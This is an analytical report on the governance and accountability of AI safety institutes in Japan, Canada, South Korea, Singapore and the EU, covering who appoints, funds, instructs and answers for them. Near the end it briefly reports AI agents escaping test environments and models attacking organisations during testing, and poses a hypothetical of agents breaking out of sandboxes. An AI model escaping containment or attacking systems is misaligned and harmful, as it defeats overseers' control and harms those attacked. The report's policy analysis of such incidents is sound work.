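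IPA is an incorporated administrative agency, a type of Japanese public body with its own legal identity. The responsible minister, in IPA's case the economy minister, appoints its president and sets its goals for several years at a time. This gives the institute a clear reporting line for its contracts, offices and accounts. In July 2026, *About the AI Safety Institute* (2026), AISI Japan's own overview, still placed the institute's secretariat at IPA.

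The first director of Japan's institute, Akiko Murakami, took the post while remaining an executive officer and chief data officer at the insurance company Sompo Japan, according to a 2024 presentation (Murakami, *AI Safety in Support of Japan's AI Strategy*). The institute did not answer to Sompo, but Murakami did, and Sompo could reward her or dismiss her from her job there. An insurer is a less worrying second employer than an AI developer would be, although insurers use AI and may have to pay for the damage it causes. The arrangement probably helped the government recruit someone with industry experience, but it also meant that the director had another senior job to do.

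The institute's leadership grew slightly in its first months. At the end of February 2024, Murakami and a secretary general attended a government meeting for the institute. By June, the secretary general was also a deputy director, and the institute had a second deputy director.

### What the council can decide

The council is formally called a liaison meeting of ministries, agencies and other bodies concerned with the institute. It first met on 29 February 2024, fifteen days after the institute opened. Sanae Takaichi, then the minister for science and technology policy, gave the opening address, and a Cabinet Office official moderated. Ten government bodies attended, counting the national security and cybersecurity offices of the Cabinet Secretariat separately, along with five research and technology organisations. The Cabinet Office's *Minutes of the First AISI Liaison Meeting* (2024) name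 22 participants. The meeting lasted 35 minutes.

The second meeting took place online in June 2024 and lasted an hour. The Cabinet Office provided the secretariat, and Yutaka Matsuo, a professor at the University of Tokyo, attended as an outside expert (*Minutes of the Second AISI Liaison Meeting* (2024)). The third meeting was in March 2025 and was also online and an hour long. By then the health, agriculture and transport ministries had joined, bringing the number of government bodies to thirteen (*Minutes of the Third AISI Liaison Meeting* (2025)).

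The council thus met for 155 minutes in its first thirteen months. That was enough time to hear the institute's plans and raise an objection, but far too little to choose models for testing, check results or approve individual reports. Somebody else must have made those decisions between meetings, most likely the director, IPA or officials at the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office officials also had the advantage of running the meetings.

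Japanese ministries generally use liaison meetings to reach agreement and seldom outvote one another there. If this council works the same way, each new member makes agreement a little harder. Suppose each government body objects to 5% of proposals, independently of the others. At least one body would then object to 40% of proposals with ten bodies (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 49% with thirteen. The real effect is probably much smaller, because members such as the agriculture ministry have little reason to object to, for example, a test of whether a model helps hackers. New members could also make the council more cautious without objecting to anything, since officials tend to remove controversial proposals before a meeting.

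### The AI law and the Prime Minister

Japan's 2025 AI law created an AI strategy headquarters above the council, made up of all the ministers and led by the Prime Minister. An outline of the law published by the Foreign Press Center Japan (FPCJ, 2025) describes this as strengthening the government's central command. The law also requires the government to draw up a basic plan for AI, prepare guidelines and look into cases in which AI has violated people's rights. Companies have a duty to cooperate with the government's measures.

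According to the same briefing, the institute is responsible for research on AI security, analysis and the development of tools. This is a more ambitious role than in 2024, when it expected to do no research and development of its own.

The Prime Minister can now settle disagreements between ministries about the institute in a body that has a legal basis. Takaichi, who opened the council's first meeting, became Prime Minister in October 2025 and so came to lead the headquarters. But the headquarters, a committee of all the ministers, is even less suited than the council to approving a particular test. The law clarified who decides on general direction but did not change the institute's host, so the institute's daily work may have changed little.

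### From an international exercise to a conference paper

The Japanese institute's work can reach the public through conference presentations, as it did after a joint test of AI models. The international network of AI safety institutes, which the United States initiated in November 2024, organised exercises in which members jointly tested models. One technical track covered cybersecurity and performance in several languages. The Japanese participants presented their work at the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence on 29 May 2025 (Tsukiji, Kashiwada and colleagues, *On the Joint Testing Exercise in the AISI International Network*).

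The paper had seven authors. Two listed the AI Safety Institute, but both also had a second affiliation, Murakami with Sompo Japan and the other with IPA. Of the remaining five, two worked for a company called SherLOCK, two for the University of Tokyo and one for the National Institute of Informatics.

The network commissioned the exercise, and the Japanese institute agreed to take part. The conference programme does not show who in the government approved this or cleared the results for publication, but conference programmes rarely do. The council met only once between the network's launch and the presentation, so it may have discussed the exercise but can hardly have supervised each stage. Murakami co-wrote the paper, so she presumably approved it. She and the author from the National Institute of Informatics also helped to organise the conference session, so acceptance there provided little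 outside check.

This informality seems harmless for a paper about methods, and it probably saved time. It would work poorly for a discovery that a model could help someone attack a power grid. The police, the defence ministry and the economy ministry might all expect to be consulted, and the director could not tell from the rule used for the conference paper which of them could stop publication.

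### Multiple or collective principals?

Both institutes combine the two types. In France, SGDSN and DGE act as a collective principal when they agree on a work programme, but each of the four members also takes orders from its own superiors. In Japan, the council resembles a collective principal on general direction if its members must agree and the institute must follow their decision. If the council's members only exchange information, the arrangement is closer to a duty to consult. In either case, the economy minister has separate power over the institute through IPA.

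| Power | INESIA | Japan's institute |
|---|---|---|
| Appoints and dismisses the head | Each member has its own head; unclear for INESIA as a whole | Unclear |
| Sets the budget | The members' own funders, with support from France 2030 | Apparently the economy ministry, through IPA |
| Gives instructions | SGDSN and DGE jointly, and each member's own superior | The council on general direction, below the Prime Minister's headquarters since 2025; IPA as host |
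| Approves publication | Unclear | Unclear; probably the director for scientific papers |
| Answers to the legislature | AI minister for DGE's part, Prime Minister for SGDSN's | Economy minister for IPA; unclear for the council's decisions |

The theory of collective principals predicts that instructions will come late and leave out whatever the superiors disagree about. INESIA waited a year, and its programme has no public deadlines, which fits the prediction reasonably well. But the AI minister changed during that year, and the European Commission was proposing to delay parts of the AI Act that INESIA was supposed to support, so a single superior might also have waited. Japan fits less well. Its council met within fifteen days despite having at least five times as many government bodies as INESIA has steering offices, although meeting is easier than agreeing on eleven projects.

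When their superiors act separately, staff can be expected to favour whoever controls their pay and careers. In both countries that is the home organisation, whether LNE, ANSSI, IPA or an insurance company. The most direct test would be how much time these staff spend on the shared institute, but nobody has published those figures. It would also support the prediction if INESIA's projects led by one member finish well before those shared by several, which could be checked when the programme ends in 2027.

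## Canada, South Korea and Singapore: institutes run by research organisations

Canada, South Korea and Singapore rely on existing research organisations to do most of the work of their AI safety institutes. In each country, a ministry or public agency sponsors the institute, and the research organisations host it. Japan's institute also has a host, but a council of ministries gives it general direction.

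Sponsors and hosts control researchers by different means. A sponsor can attach conditions to its money, ask for reports and decline to renew a grant. A host decides on pay and promotion, and applies its own rules on ethics, secrecy and ownership. Suppose a minister wants to delay a report on a dangerous model by two months. If the researchers are civil servants in the minister's department, the minister can normally just instruct them to wait. If they work for a university, the minister has to find a clause in the funding agreement that allows a delay, persuade the university, or hint that the next grant is at risk.

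### Canada's two streams of research

The Canadian institute belongs to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal innovation ministry. François-Philippe Champagne, then the minister, launched it in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), an office within ISED oversees the research agenda and deals with foreign partners, and the research is split into two streams. CIFAR, a research charity that has helped the government carry out its AI strategy since 2017, funds projects that researchers propose. The National Research Council, the federal government's research agency, carries out projects that serve government priorities such as cybersecurity.

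CIFAR received C$27 million, more than half of the original budget, and directs its stream with Canada's three national AI institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montréal and Vector in Toronto. It receives the money under a contribution agreement, a federal funding contract that requires the recipient to account for its spending. ISED's arrangement with the National Research Council is a memorandum of understanding, the usual form of agreement between two parts of the same government. By late 2025 the institute had started 13 projects in CIFAR's stream, on subjects such as deepfake detection and the risks of autonomous AI agents, according to ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing that helps the minister answer questions in the House of Commons.

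ISED can influence which projects CIFAR funds but does not pick them. CIFAR's October 2025 call for proposals, *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety*, offered up to C$70,000 a year for two years to as many as six projects. Applicants had to explain how their work addressed the institute's research priorities. CIFAR's research council and outside experts scored the proposals on potential social impact (35%), originality and significance (25%), the applicants' record (15%), feasibility (15%) and the mix of disciplines in the team (10%). Fit with the institute's priorities was not a separate criterion, and CIFAR welcomed topics not listed in the call. The winners report to CIFAR rather than to the ministry.

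*CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership* (Brooks, 2025) lists eleven members of the research council, including the programme's two co-directors. Only one comes from the National Research Council, so the government has little influence on it. But eight hold posts at Amii, Mila or Vector, or research chairs linked to them, and their colleagues at those institutes are obvious candidates for the grants. Conflicts of interest in this stream therefore seem more likely between academics than between academics and a minister. The outside experts reduce that risk, although the call has no rule on when a council member must step aside.

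The co-directors also made choices that a minister might otherwise have had to defend. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reported that they would begin with known and emerging risks rather than possible threats from AI to humanity's survival, and would not fund work on AI's environmental effects. They explained these choices openly in a webinar, and the 2025 call gave more attention to the most advanced models. Still, a member of Parliament who disagreed with the original choice would have had to question a minister who had not made it.

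Neither the founding announcement nor ISED's briefing mentions who owns the results. The co-directors said in the webinar that the programme's work would generally be public and open source. However, the 2025 call lets researchers spend grant money on creating and protecting intellectual property, which suggests that they or their universities can keep some rights. According to testimony on openparliament.ca, when the government funded earlier AI research through CIFAR, it required the charity to write an intellectual property policy because Canadian research institutions each had their own.

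In the National Research Council's stream, the Crown normally owns what federal employees produce, though joint projects can have different terms. If a council scientist and a professor in Toronto each built a deepfake detector for the institute, the ministry could probably use the scientist's immediately but might need a licence for the professor's unless the code was open source.

Canada also promised up to C$1 million, paid through CIFAR, to a fund that the British institute leads. The fund supports research on AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). Researchers apply through the British institute, so a Canadian minister could have to answer for grants that officials in London helped to choose.

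### The minister's request about OpenAI

The clearest public example of a minister instructing one of the three institutes followed a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the shooter from ChatGPT in June 2025 over worrisome interactions but had not told the police. After meeting OpenAI's chief executive in March, Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, announced that he would ask Canada's institute to examine the company's model and advise his office (Global News, *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting*, 2026).

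On April 10 Solomon said the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report, according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). Twenty days later he said the process was not finished. The institute was still settling what it would get from the company, including sensitive information about algorithms (Narcity's *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating*). The first statement was probably premature, though the access may have narrowed. The public heard about the institute's access only from the minister.

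Solomon also promised that "we will get accountability", meaning accountability from OpenAI. In Bovens's terms, he was the forum, OpenAI was the actor and the institute was collecting the information he needed to judge the company. Since the institute's advice was for his office, he would presumably decide how much of it to publish.

Access was slow because the institute has no regulatory authority and had to negotiate with OpenAI. A directorate inside the ministry would have had the same problem, so the host arrangement does not explain the delay. The delay mattered because Solomon wanted to see OpenAI's information before deciding on regulation. Urgent requests like this suit the government's own staff. CIFAR's grant holders could hardly have done the job faster, since the 2025 call opened in October for projects that would start by the end of March.

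### New Canadian money in 2026

In its June 2026 AI strategy, the government promised the institute another C$50 million to track emerging risks, advance technical research and carry out "transparent evaluations" of AI models. ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* does not divide the money between CIFAR, the National Research Council and the ministry's office. On December 3, Solomon announced C$2 million more for research on cyber defence, days after an apparent attack on federal systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations (Global News, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*, 2026). By funding a specific topic in this way, a sponsor can change an institute's priorities without giving its researchers orders.

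The strategy also commits the government to helping Canadian AI companies grow, partly by becoming their customer. It names Cohere among the country's model developers, and the institute has an agreement to work with Cohere on safety research and testing. If a test found a serious flaw in a Cohere model that the government was about to buy, ISED would have reason to keep quiet as well as to warn other departments.

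Researchers in CIFAR's stream would be freer to publish such a finding, but joint model tests with foreign institutes belong to the government's stream, according to the institute's page, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. In Canada, the work most independent of ministers is therefore research on methods, which is less likely to embarrass them than a failed test. The institute did publish advice in July 2026 on what AI evaluators should disclose about their tests, and the public could reasonably judge the institute's own reports by it.

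### South Korea: an institute inside an institute

South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, announced in May 2024 that the government would open an AI safety institute at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) (Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024)). ETRI, a large state laboratory, answers to the National Research Council of Science and Technology, which oversees the government's scientific institutes and appoints their heads. The science ministry supervises the council, so it can influence the safety institute through the council and ETRI's president, as well as directly as the institute's sponsor.

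The ministry and the research council could give conflicting instructions. For example, the ministry might want ten more evaluators to test a new model when the council has told ETRI to limit hiring. The safety institute's director could agree with the ministry about the test and still be unable to recruit anyone. The director would have to take the problem to ETRI's president, whose job depends on the council. In principle, the ministry could resolve the conflict because it oversees both ETRI and the council, but only if the officials who supervise research institutes talk to those who handle AI.

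Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reported a roughly similar problem when the Korean institute started, listing a shortage of staff for international cooperation among the limits of making it an affiliate of ETRI. This is weak evidence against hosting the institute at ETRI, because almost any new institute is short of staff when it opens, and an independent one would also have needed its own offices and administrators.

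ETRI may have helped with recruitment in other ways. Its president, Bang Seung-chan, spoke publicly about finding a leading scholar to be the first director and hinted at Ha Jung-woo, who led an AI centre at the technology company Naver, as a candidate. Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute* linked the search to looser rules for public research institutes, which made it easier to hire such people. Kim Myung-joo became the first director when the institute opened in November 2024.

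Kim stressed that the institute was not a regulator and would help Korean AI companies expand abroad. The institute also became the hub of a consortium of 24 companies and research organisations. Its two superiors, a science ministry that promotes the technology industry and a laboratory that works with that industry, are unlikely to object to this role. Neither has much reason to welcome bad news about a Korean model, so the risk that they agree is greater than the risk that they disagree.

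### What the Korean AI law changed

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Framework Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 12 covers the safety institute and is in the same chapter as the provisions on the national AI committee, according to the English contents list from the Korea Legislation Research Institute. The institute had opened by government decision shortly before the Act passed. According to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the science minister was to establish, designate or operate such an institute under the Act. The National Assembly can therefore question a named minister about the institute, and a later government would find it harder to drop the institute quietly.

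The Act also put a presidential committee above the science ministry on general AI policy. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* describes the committee as deciding policy, the ministry as carrying it out and an institute as supporting the work. An amendment promulgated two days before the Act took effect renamed the committee, expanded its membership and mandate, and created a legal basis for AI research institutes (DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*). None of the changes described in these sources took the safety institute out of ETRI, so its staff presumably still have the same employer.

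The larger change may be in how the government uses the institute's tests. The Act includes safety obligations for developers of the most advanced models, and Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* describes an institute that will oversee assessments of safety and trust. Kim's statement that the institute is not a regulator could remain true even if the ministry relies on its findings to decide whether a company has complied. A company that disputed a finding would then have to decide whether to complain to the evaluators, to ETRI as their employer or to the ministry that acted on the result. If each referred the company to another, the Act would have left no one clearly responsible for findings that now had legal effects.

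### Singapore: a research centre with a second title

Singapore's AI safety institute began as the Digital Trust Centre, which had a broader purpose. In June 2022 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which both regulates and promotes the digital industry, appointed Nanyang Technological University to set it up. The centre was to support research on technologies such as privacy protection and help local businesses and researchers in the field, according to AppliedHE's *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies*. IMDA made it the national AI safety institute on 22 May 2024, according to Nanyang Technological University's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024).

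Digital Trust Centre's *About Us* describes a S$50 million grant from IMDA and the National Research Foundation that started on 1 October 2022, almost twenty months before the centre was designated as Singapore's AI safety institute. The figure covers the whole centre, so it does not show how much Singapore spends on AI safety. The foundation is part of the Prime Minister's Office and IMDA answers to the digital ministry, so the grant connects the centre to two parts of the government. There is no public sign that the two sponsors have disagreed over it.

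The grant came from a national research plan that ran to 2025, according to IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment*. Sponsors have their best opportunity to change what a university centre does when its grant is up for renewal, because they can set new conditions without interfering in any particular project.

Public descriptions differ on how far the university's role extends. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* says the centre works "in partnership with" IMDA, but does not specify who prevails if they disagree. The institute's home page gives it the task of developing policies, while a Digital Trust Centre page mentions only scientific input to AI governance. If a policy failed and the university had only advised on it, IMDA would have to explain why it took the advice. If the university had written the policy, its researchers would also have to answer for it.

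Foreign relations are similarly shared. IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* reports discussions with the American and British institutes about joint research and gives a university email address for enquiries. The address is convenient for a foreign scientist with a technical question, but would be less helpful to a member of Singapore's parliament trying to find out who had agreed to share a test result.

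### The five powers in three countries

| Power | Canada | South Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appoints and dismisses the head | Apparently ISED for its office; CIFAR for its own programme | Unclear; ETRI's president led the search for the first director | Apparently the university; the sponsors' role is unclear |
| Sets the budget | ISED, with money from Parliament | Apparently the science ministry, through ETRI | IMDA and the National Research Foundation, by grant |
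| Gives instructions | ISED and its minister for government projects; CIFAR within the institute's priorities for grants | Science ministry as sponsor and ETRI as host, within the national committee's policy | The university's centre, in partnership with IMDA |
| Approves publication | Unclear for government projects; grant research is generally public | Unclear | Unclear |
| Answers to the legislature | AI minister | Science minister | Digital minister for IMDA; unclear for the institute as a whole |

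Canada's institute comes closest to answering to a single authority, because one ministry leads it and a named minister answers for it, although CIFAR has real freedom in its own stream. South Korean law is clear about the minister, but the research organisation that hosts the institute has its own superior. Singapore's arrangement is the hardest to follow from outside, partly because partners can work together well for years without writing down who decides. In all three countries, as in Britain, France and Japan, the rule for approving sensitive findings is the least clear part of the arrangement.

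### Whether distance protects findings

There is no public case in these countries of a sponsor trying to suppress a finding or a host refusing to withhold one, so the argument that hosts protect evaluators rests mainly on what sponsors and hosts could do. White House officials reportedly stopped the US center's model assessments by issuing an instruction. A Canadian minister who wanted to stop a CIFAR-funded professor from publishing would have to involve the charity and probably the university, and either could object or tell the press.

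That protection works only if the host is willing to use it, and all three hosts depend on their governments for far more than AI safety. CIFAR has a part in the national AI strategy, ETRI is a state laboratory, and Nanyang Technological University needs public money for many other projects. Even without a threat from the sponsor, a university president might hesitate to defend an awkward paper because hundreds of other researchers rely on grants from the same sponsors. CIFAR describes its programme, in a single paragraph, as independent and as a core component of the government's institute. Both descriptions are accurate as long as CIFAR and the government agree.

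Academic norms can also work against safety. Suppose a doctoral student at the Singapore centre discovers a way to make several models give dangerous advice about viruses. The student needs a publication to graduate and the next conference deadline is in three weeks, but IMDA wants to give the developers ninety days to fix the problem. A ministry would probably wait the ninety days. At a university, the supervisor might reasonably argue that funding the research does not give IMDA the right to delay a thesis. Without an agreed rule, the outcome would depend on which side held out longer.

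Distance from government helps most with recruitment, although the researchers it attracts contribute only part of their time. Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis could lead CIFAR's programme while remaining professors in Toronto and Montréal, and few people in their position would give up a professorship for a government job. But a Catalyst grant of C$70,000 a year pays for roughly one junior researcher, and the professor in charge still has courses to teach. This arrangement suits a two-year study of how people respond to AI-generated content, but it is a poor way to staff a team that must test a new model in the week before its release.

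How the institutes treat domestic companies would be better evidence of their independence than these arrangements are. If the Canadian institute publicly criticised a Cohere model, or the Korean institute a Naver model, it would be acting against the wishes of its ministry and much of the local research community. The hosts would deserve some of the credit if such assessments appeared as readily as critical ones of foreign models. If they appeared only after long delays, outsiders would need to know whether the sponsor, the host or the company had caused the delays, and none of the three governments currently makes that easy to find out.

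## The European Union and Southeast Asia: bodies that serve many states

The European Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) each have a body that deals with AI risks for their member states, 27 in the EU and eleven in ASEAN. The EU's AI Office nevertheless has one of the clearest reporting lines of any institute, because the member states gave the relevant powers to the European Commission, the EU's executive. ASEAN's governments kept those powers, so the ASEAN AI Safety Network depends on their agreement.

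### An office inside the Commission

The Commission set up the AI Office in early 2024, before the EU formally adopted its AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) makes the Office part of the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT), the Commission's department for digital policy, and subject to that department's annual plan. The Office's officials come from DG CNECT's staff, and the EU's Digital Europe spending programme covers its running costs. The director-general could therefore draw on the Office's staff when another digital law needed more people to enforce it.

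The AI Act confirmed this arrangement. It gives the Commission exclusive powers over the providers of general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the Office. But the Act's definition, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, describes the Office as a "function" of the Commission and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. If a clause empowers "the AI Office" to fine a company, the power therefore belongs to the Commission, not to the Office's head.

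The head of the Office answers to the director-general of DG CNECT, who answers to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. Virkkunen is one of the 27 commissioners who form the college, which takes the Commission's formal decisions, by majority vote if necessary. The college answers to the European Parliament, which can question Virkkunen and, by a two-thirds vote, force the whole Commission to resign. Parliament cannot dismiss Virkkunen or the head of the Office individually, and it seems very unlikely to force out all 27 commissioners over one poor evaluation.

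The college is a collective principal made up of one commissioner proposed by each member state, but the EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government. A French minister who wanted the Office to leave a French developer alone would have to persuade the Commission rather than give it an order. The college also has a voting rule, apparently unlike the three officials who reportedly shared management of the US center.

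### Instructions, advice and scrutiny

Only the Commission can tell the Office what to do. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, names three bodies that assist with enforcement: the AI Board, the scientific panel and the advisory forum. Others outside the Office judge its work.

| Body | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Board, with one representative per member state | Advise the Commission, which must consult it before evaluating a model | Order an evaluation or block a fine |
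| Scientific panel of independent experts | Alert the Office to a dangerous model | Oblige the Commission to act |
| Advisory forum of companies, researchers and civil society | Give opinions | Direct or decide a case |
| European Parliament | Question commissioners, vote on laws and the budget, remove the whole Commission | Instruct the Office or dismiss its head |
| European Court of Auditors | Audit the Commission's spending and its results | Impose penalties |
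| European Ombudsman | Investigate complaints of bad administration and recommend remedies | Enforce its recommendations |
| Court of Justice of the EU | Annul decisions and change fines | Start a case on its own initiative |

The advisers depend on the Office. It provides the Board's secretariat, organises its meetings and prepares its documents, so the member states get much of their information about the Office from the Office itself. The scientific panel has 60 members, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, and the Commission can hire any of them as an evaluator without an open call. This lets the Commission find qualified people quickly, but an expert who hopes for such work may be slower to criticise it.

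Member states have more control over general rules than over individual cases. When the Commission wrote its procedures for AI fines in July 2026, it had to submit them to a committee of national representatives, where a large enough majority could have blocked them. Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments, can each withdraw certain powers that they delegated to the Commission, including the power to change the threshold at which a model counts as posing a "systemic risk". By Hawkins and colleagues' test, this makes both of them principals of the Commission for that task. Neither can use this power to stop the Office from testing a particular model.

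### A fine from warning to judgment

In a hypothetical case, a company with annual worldwide sales of €20 billion releases a model for running AI agents. A small software firm that builds on the model notices that the agents sometimes break out of the closed environments where they are supposed to work. The AI Act requires companies to assess this risk for the most advanced models, and the firm suspects that this company never did.

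The firm can complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). An employee of the company could use a separate whistleblower tool, and the scientific panel could send an alert. The Commission decides whether to pursue these warnings, so none of them opens a case automatically.

The Office's staff would probably begin by asking the company for documents, and the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading reply. If the documents are not enough, the Commission can consult the Board and then evaluate the model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure and allows the Commission to demand source code, the model's weights and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal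 what the evaluators are doing. The British and American institutes have to negotiate for such access.

Outside experts can carry out the evaluation. The Commission must first check whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with the company, and whether the two have had a contract in at least the previous twelve months. The company may object to the choice, but the Commission decides whether to keep the expert.

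The Commission then decides whether to open formal proceedings. In an emergency, it can order interim measures without waiting for them if there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the law. These measures can include keeping the model off the market.

If the case continues, the company receives preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. It can see the documents the findings mention, with secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can normally see a fuller version of the file. Internal documents of the Commission, the Board and the scientific panel stay closed, so the company might never learn whether the evaluators had recommended a smaller fine than the commissioners chose.

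The European Commission's *Article 101* limits fines to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the invented company could pay up to €600 million. Virkkunen would normally take a fine of this size to the college. If the college chose €200 million, the Commission would inform the Board "as appropriate", and the company could challenge the fine in court. The EU's judges can cancel, reduce or increase it.

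Someone is accountable at every stage of this case. The Office's staff answer to their superiors for the evidence, Virkkunen can face questions in Parliament, and the Commission has to defend the fine in court. Scrutiny is much weaker if the Commission decides not to act. There is then no fine for a court to review, and the software firm has a right to comment before the case closes only if its complaint led to formal proceedings. Parliament could still ask Virkkunen why the Commission did nothing, if its members had heard about the complaint.

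The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Steps such as a request for documents restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years, and time spent in court does not count. A Commission that wanted to avoid a quarrel could therefore keep a case open through several generations of models without deciding to drop it.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's amendment to the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 and extended the Office's responsibilities from models to more of the systems built on them. The Office now has exclusive responsibility for a system if the system and its underlying model were developed by the same company or corporate group. It also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep responsibility for certain sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure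 and the courts.

This removes a possible gap in responsibility. Previously, if a company made a model and its subsidiary built a chatbot from it, Brussels could have blamed the chatbot while a national authority blamed the model. The same people now supervise both. National authorities still handle most other AI systems, and many were late to prepare. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would act as their contact point, but only eight had done so by March 2026 (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

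The Office can now enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms when investigating the systems it supervises. A national judge who has to authorise an inspection may check whether it is arbitrary or excessive, but not whether it is necessary. Only EU courts can rule on whether the Office's decision was lawful. This prevents 27 national court systems from placing conflicting demands on the Office, but leaves a company with fewer judges to turn to when inspectors arrive.

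Two smaller changes do more to make the Office accountable. If a national authority asks the Office to look into a system, the Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it declines to act. It must also publish its decisions on breaches, fines and binding commitments, and name the companies involved. Both rules apply to AI systems, but neither Article 101 nor the July procedures contains an equivalent for models. The Commission therefore has less of a duty to explain itself when it deals with models, where the danger may be greatest.

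The amendment also promises the Office "adequate resources", but it guarantees no particular sum because funding is subject to the normal budget process. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7, mentions 38 additional people who would monitor AI companies. The two figures may include some of the same recruits.

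### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission's powers to investigate and fine model providers began to apply on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' obligations did. By then the Commission already had a test case in OpenAI's July incident, in which Hugging Face, a host for AI models, was hacked. Anthropic then reported that its own models had attacked three organisations during testing. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, and called on the Office to use its powers more actively.

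The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set covering safety, security and outside evaluations, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

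In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or possibly January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The cases may be difficult because the AI Act exempts some research and the agents escaped during tests.

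The Commission could not use its powers before August, and by early December it had not opened a formal case against a model provider. That may not be slow, since a badly prepared case might fail in court. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk, had said in July that the first three to six months would "set the tone for years". SaferAI was also among the organisations behind an open letter urging the Commission to use its new powers, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

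The open letter went to Virkkunen and to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, who both belong to the College of Commissioners. In Washington that summer, two legislators worried about the same publication halt wrote to different parts of the government. Critics of the AI Office have little trouble identifying who is responsible for answering them, though they may not get the answer they want.

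### Promoting and policing AI

The founding decision gives the Office two jobs that can conflict. It must investigate breaches of the AI Act, but it must also support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and contribute to Europe's economic growth. The Office's department and the commissioner in charge of it may want to attract a developer's next data centre while the Office is deciding whether to investigate that developer's latest model.

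*European Commission prepares to launch Office for AI* (2024), a blog post based on reporting by the news outlet Euractiv, reports that Parliament originally wanted an office more like an agency. Negotiators settled for a body within the Commission with its own budget line. An EU agency has its own legal identity, staff and director, and usually a management board. Its staff could not so easily be moved to work on another digital law, and a commissioner could not simply tell its director to drop an investigation.

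Trade adds to the case for independence. After the Commission announced in July that it would fine Google €890 million under a different digital law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. The college is responsible for both trade policy and AI fines, so commissioners could delay a justified AI case to protect European car exports, and nobody outside could prove it. The Google fine also counts against this worry, since the college announced it despite the risk of angering Trump.

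The Commission's founding decision offers at least part of a defence, since it treats promoting the uptake of AI and addressing its risks as a "twin objective". A defender could add that people and companies may adopt AI more readily if they trust it. The decision also presents the Office as urgent, and a department could start work within weeks, whereas a new agency would have needed its own law. When Parliament and the member states amended the AI Act in 2026, they could have moved the Office out of the Commission, but they kept it there and gave it more powers.

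Defenders of the present arrangement can also cite EU law. In Meroni (1958), the Court of Justice ruled that an EU executive may not hand broad discretionary powers to an outside body. The Court has since relaxed this rule, and the EU's financial markets agency can fine credit rating agencies. Still, deciding whether to withdraw a model that millions of people use involves more political judgment than checking a rating agency's procedures. An agency could also weaken democratic control, because Parliament can question its director but would find it harder to blame a commissioner for the director's choices.

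The argument for independence seems more convincing for evaluations than for fines. Whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is a factual question, and the answer should not depend on trade talks. How large a fine should be, or whether to take a useful product off the market, is partly a political choice that an elected parliament should be able to challenge. An independent evaluator could therefore be required to publish its findings, while the Commission decided how to respond. Parliament would then at least know if the commissioners ignored a serious finding.

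This division would give the Commission less control over the timing of evidence in its own cases, and a company might exploit any difference between the evaluator's report and the Commission's findings. A smaller change would be to keep the evaluators in DG CNECT but give them a right to publish their conclusions after a fixed delay, though the EU has so far adopted neither arrangement.
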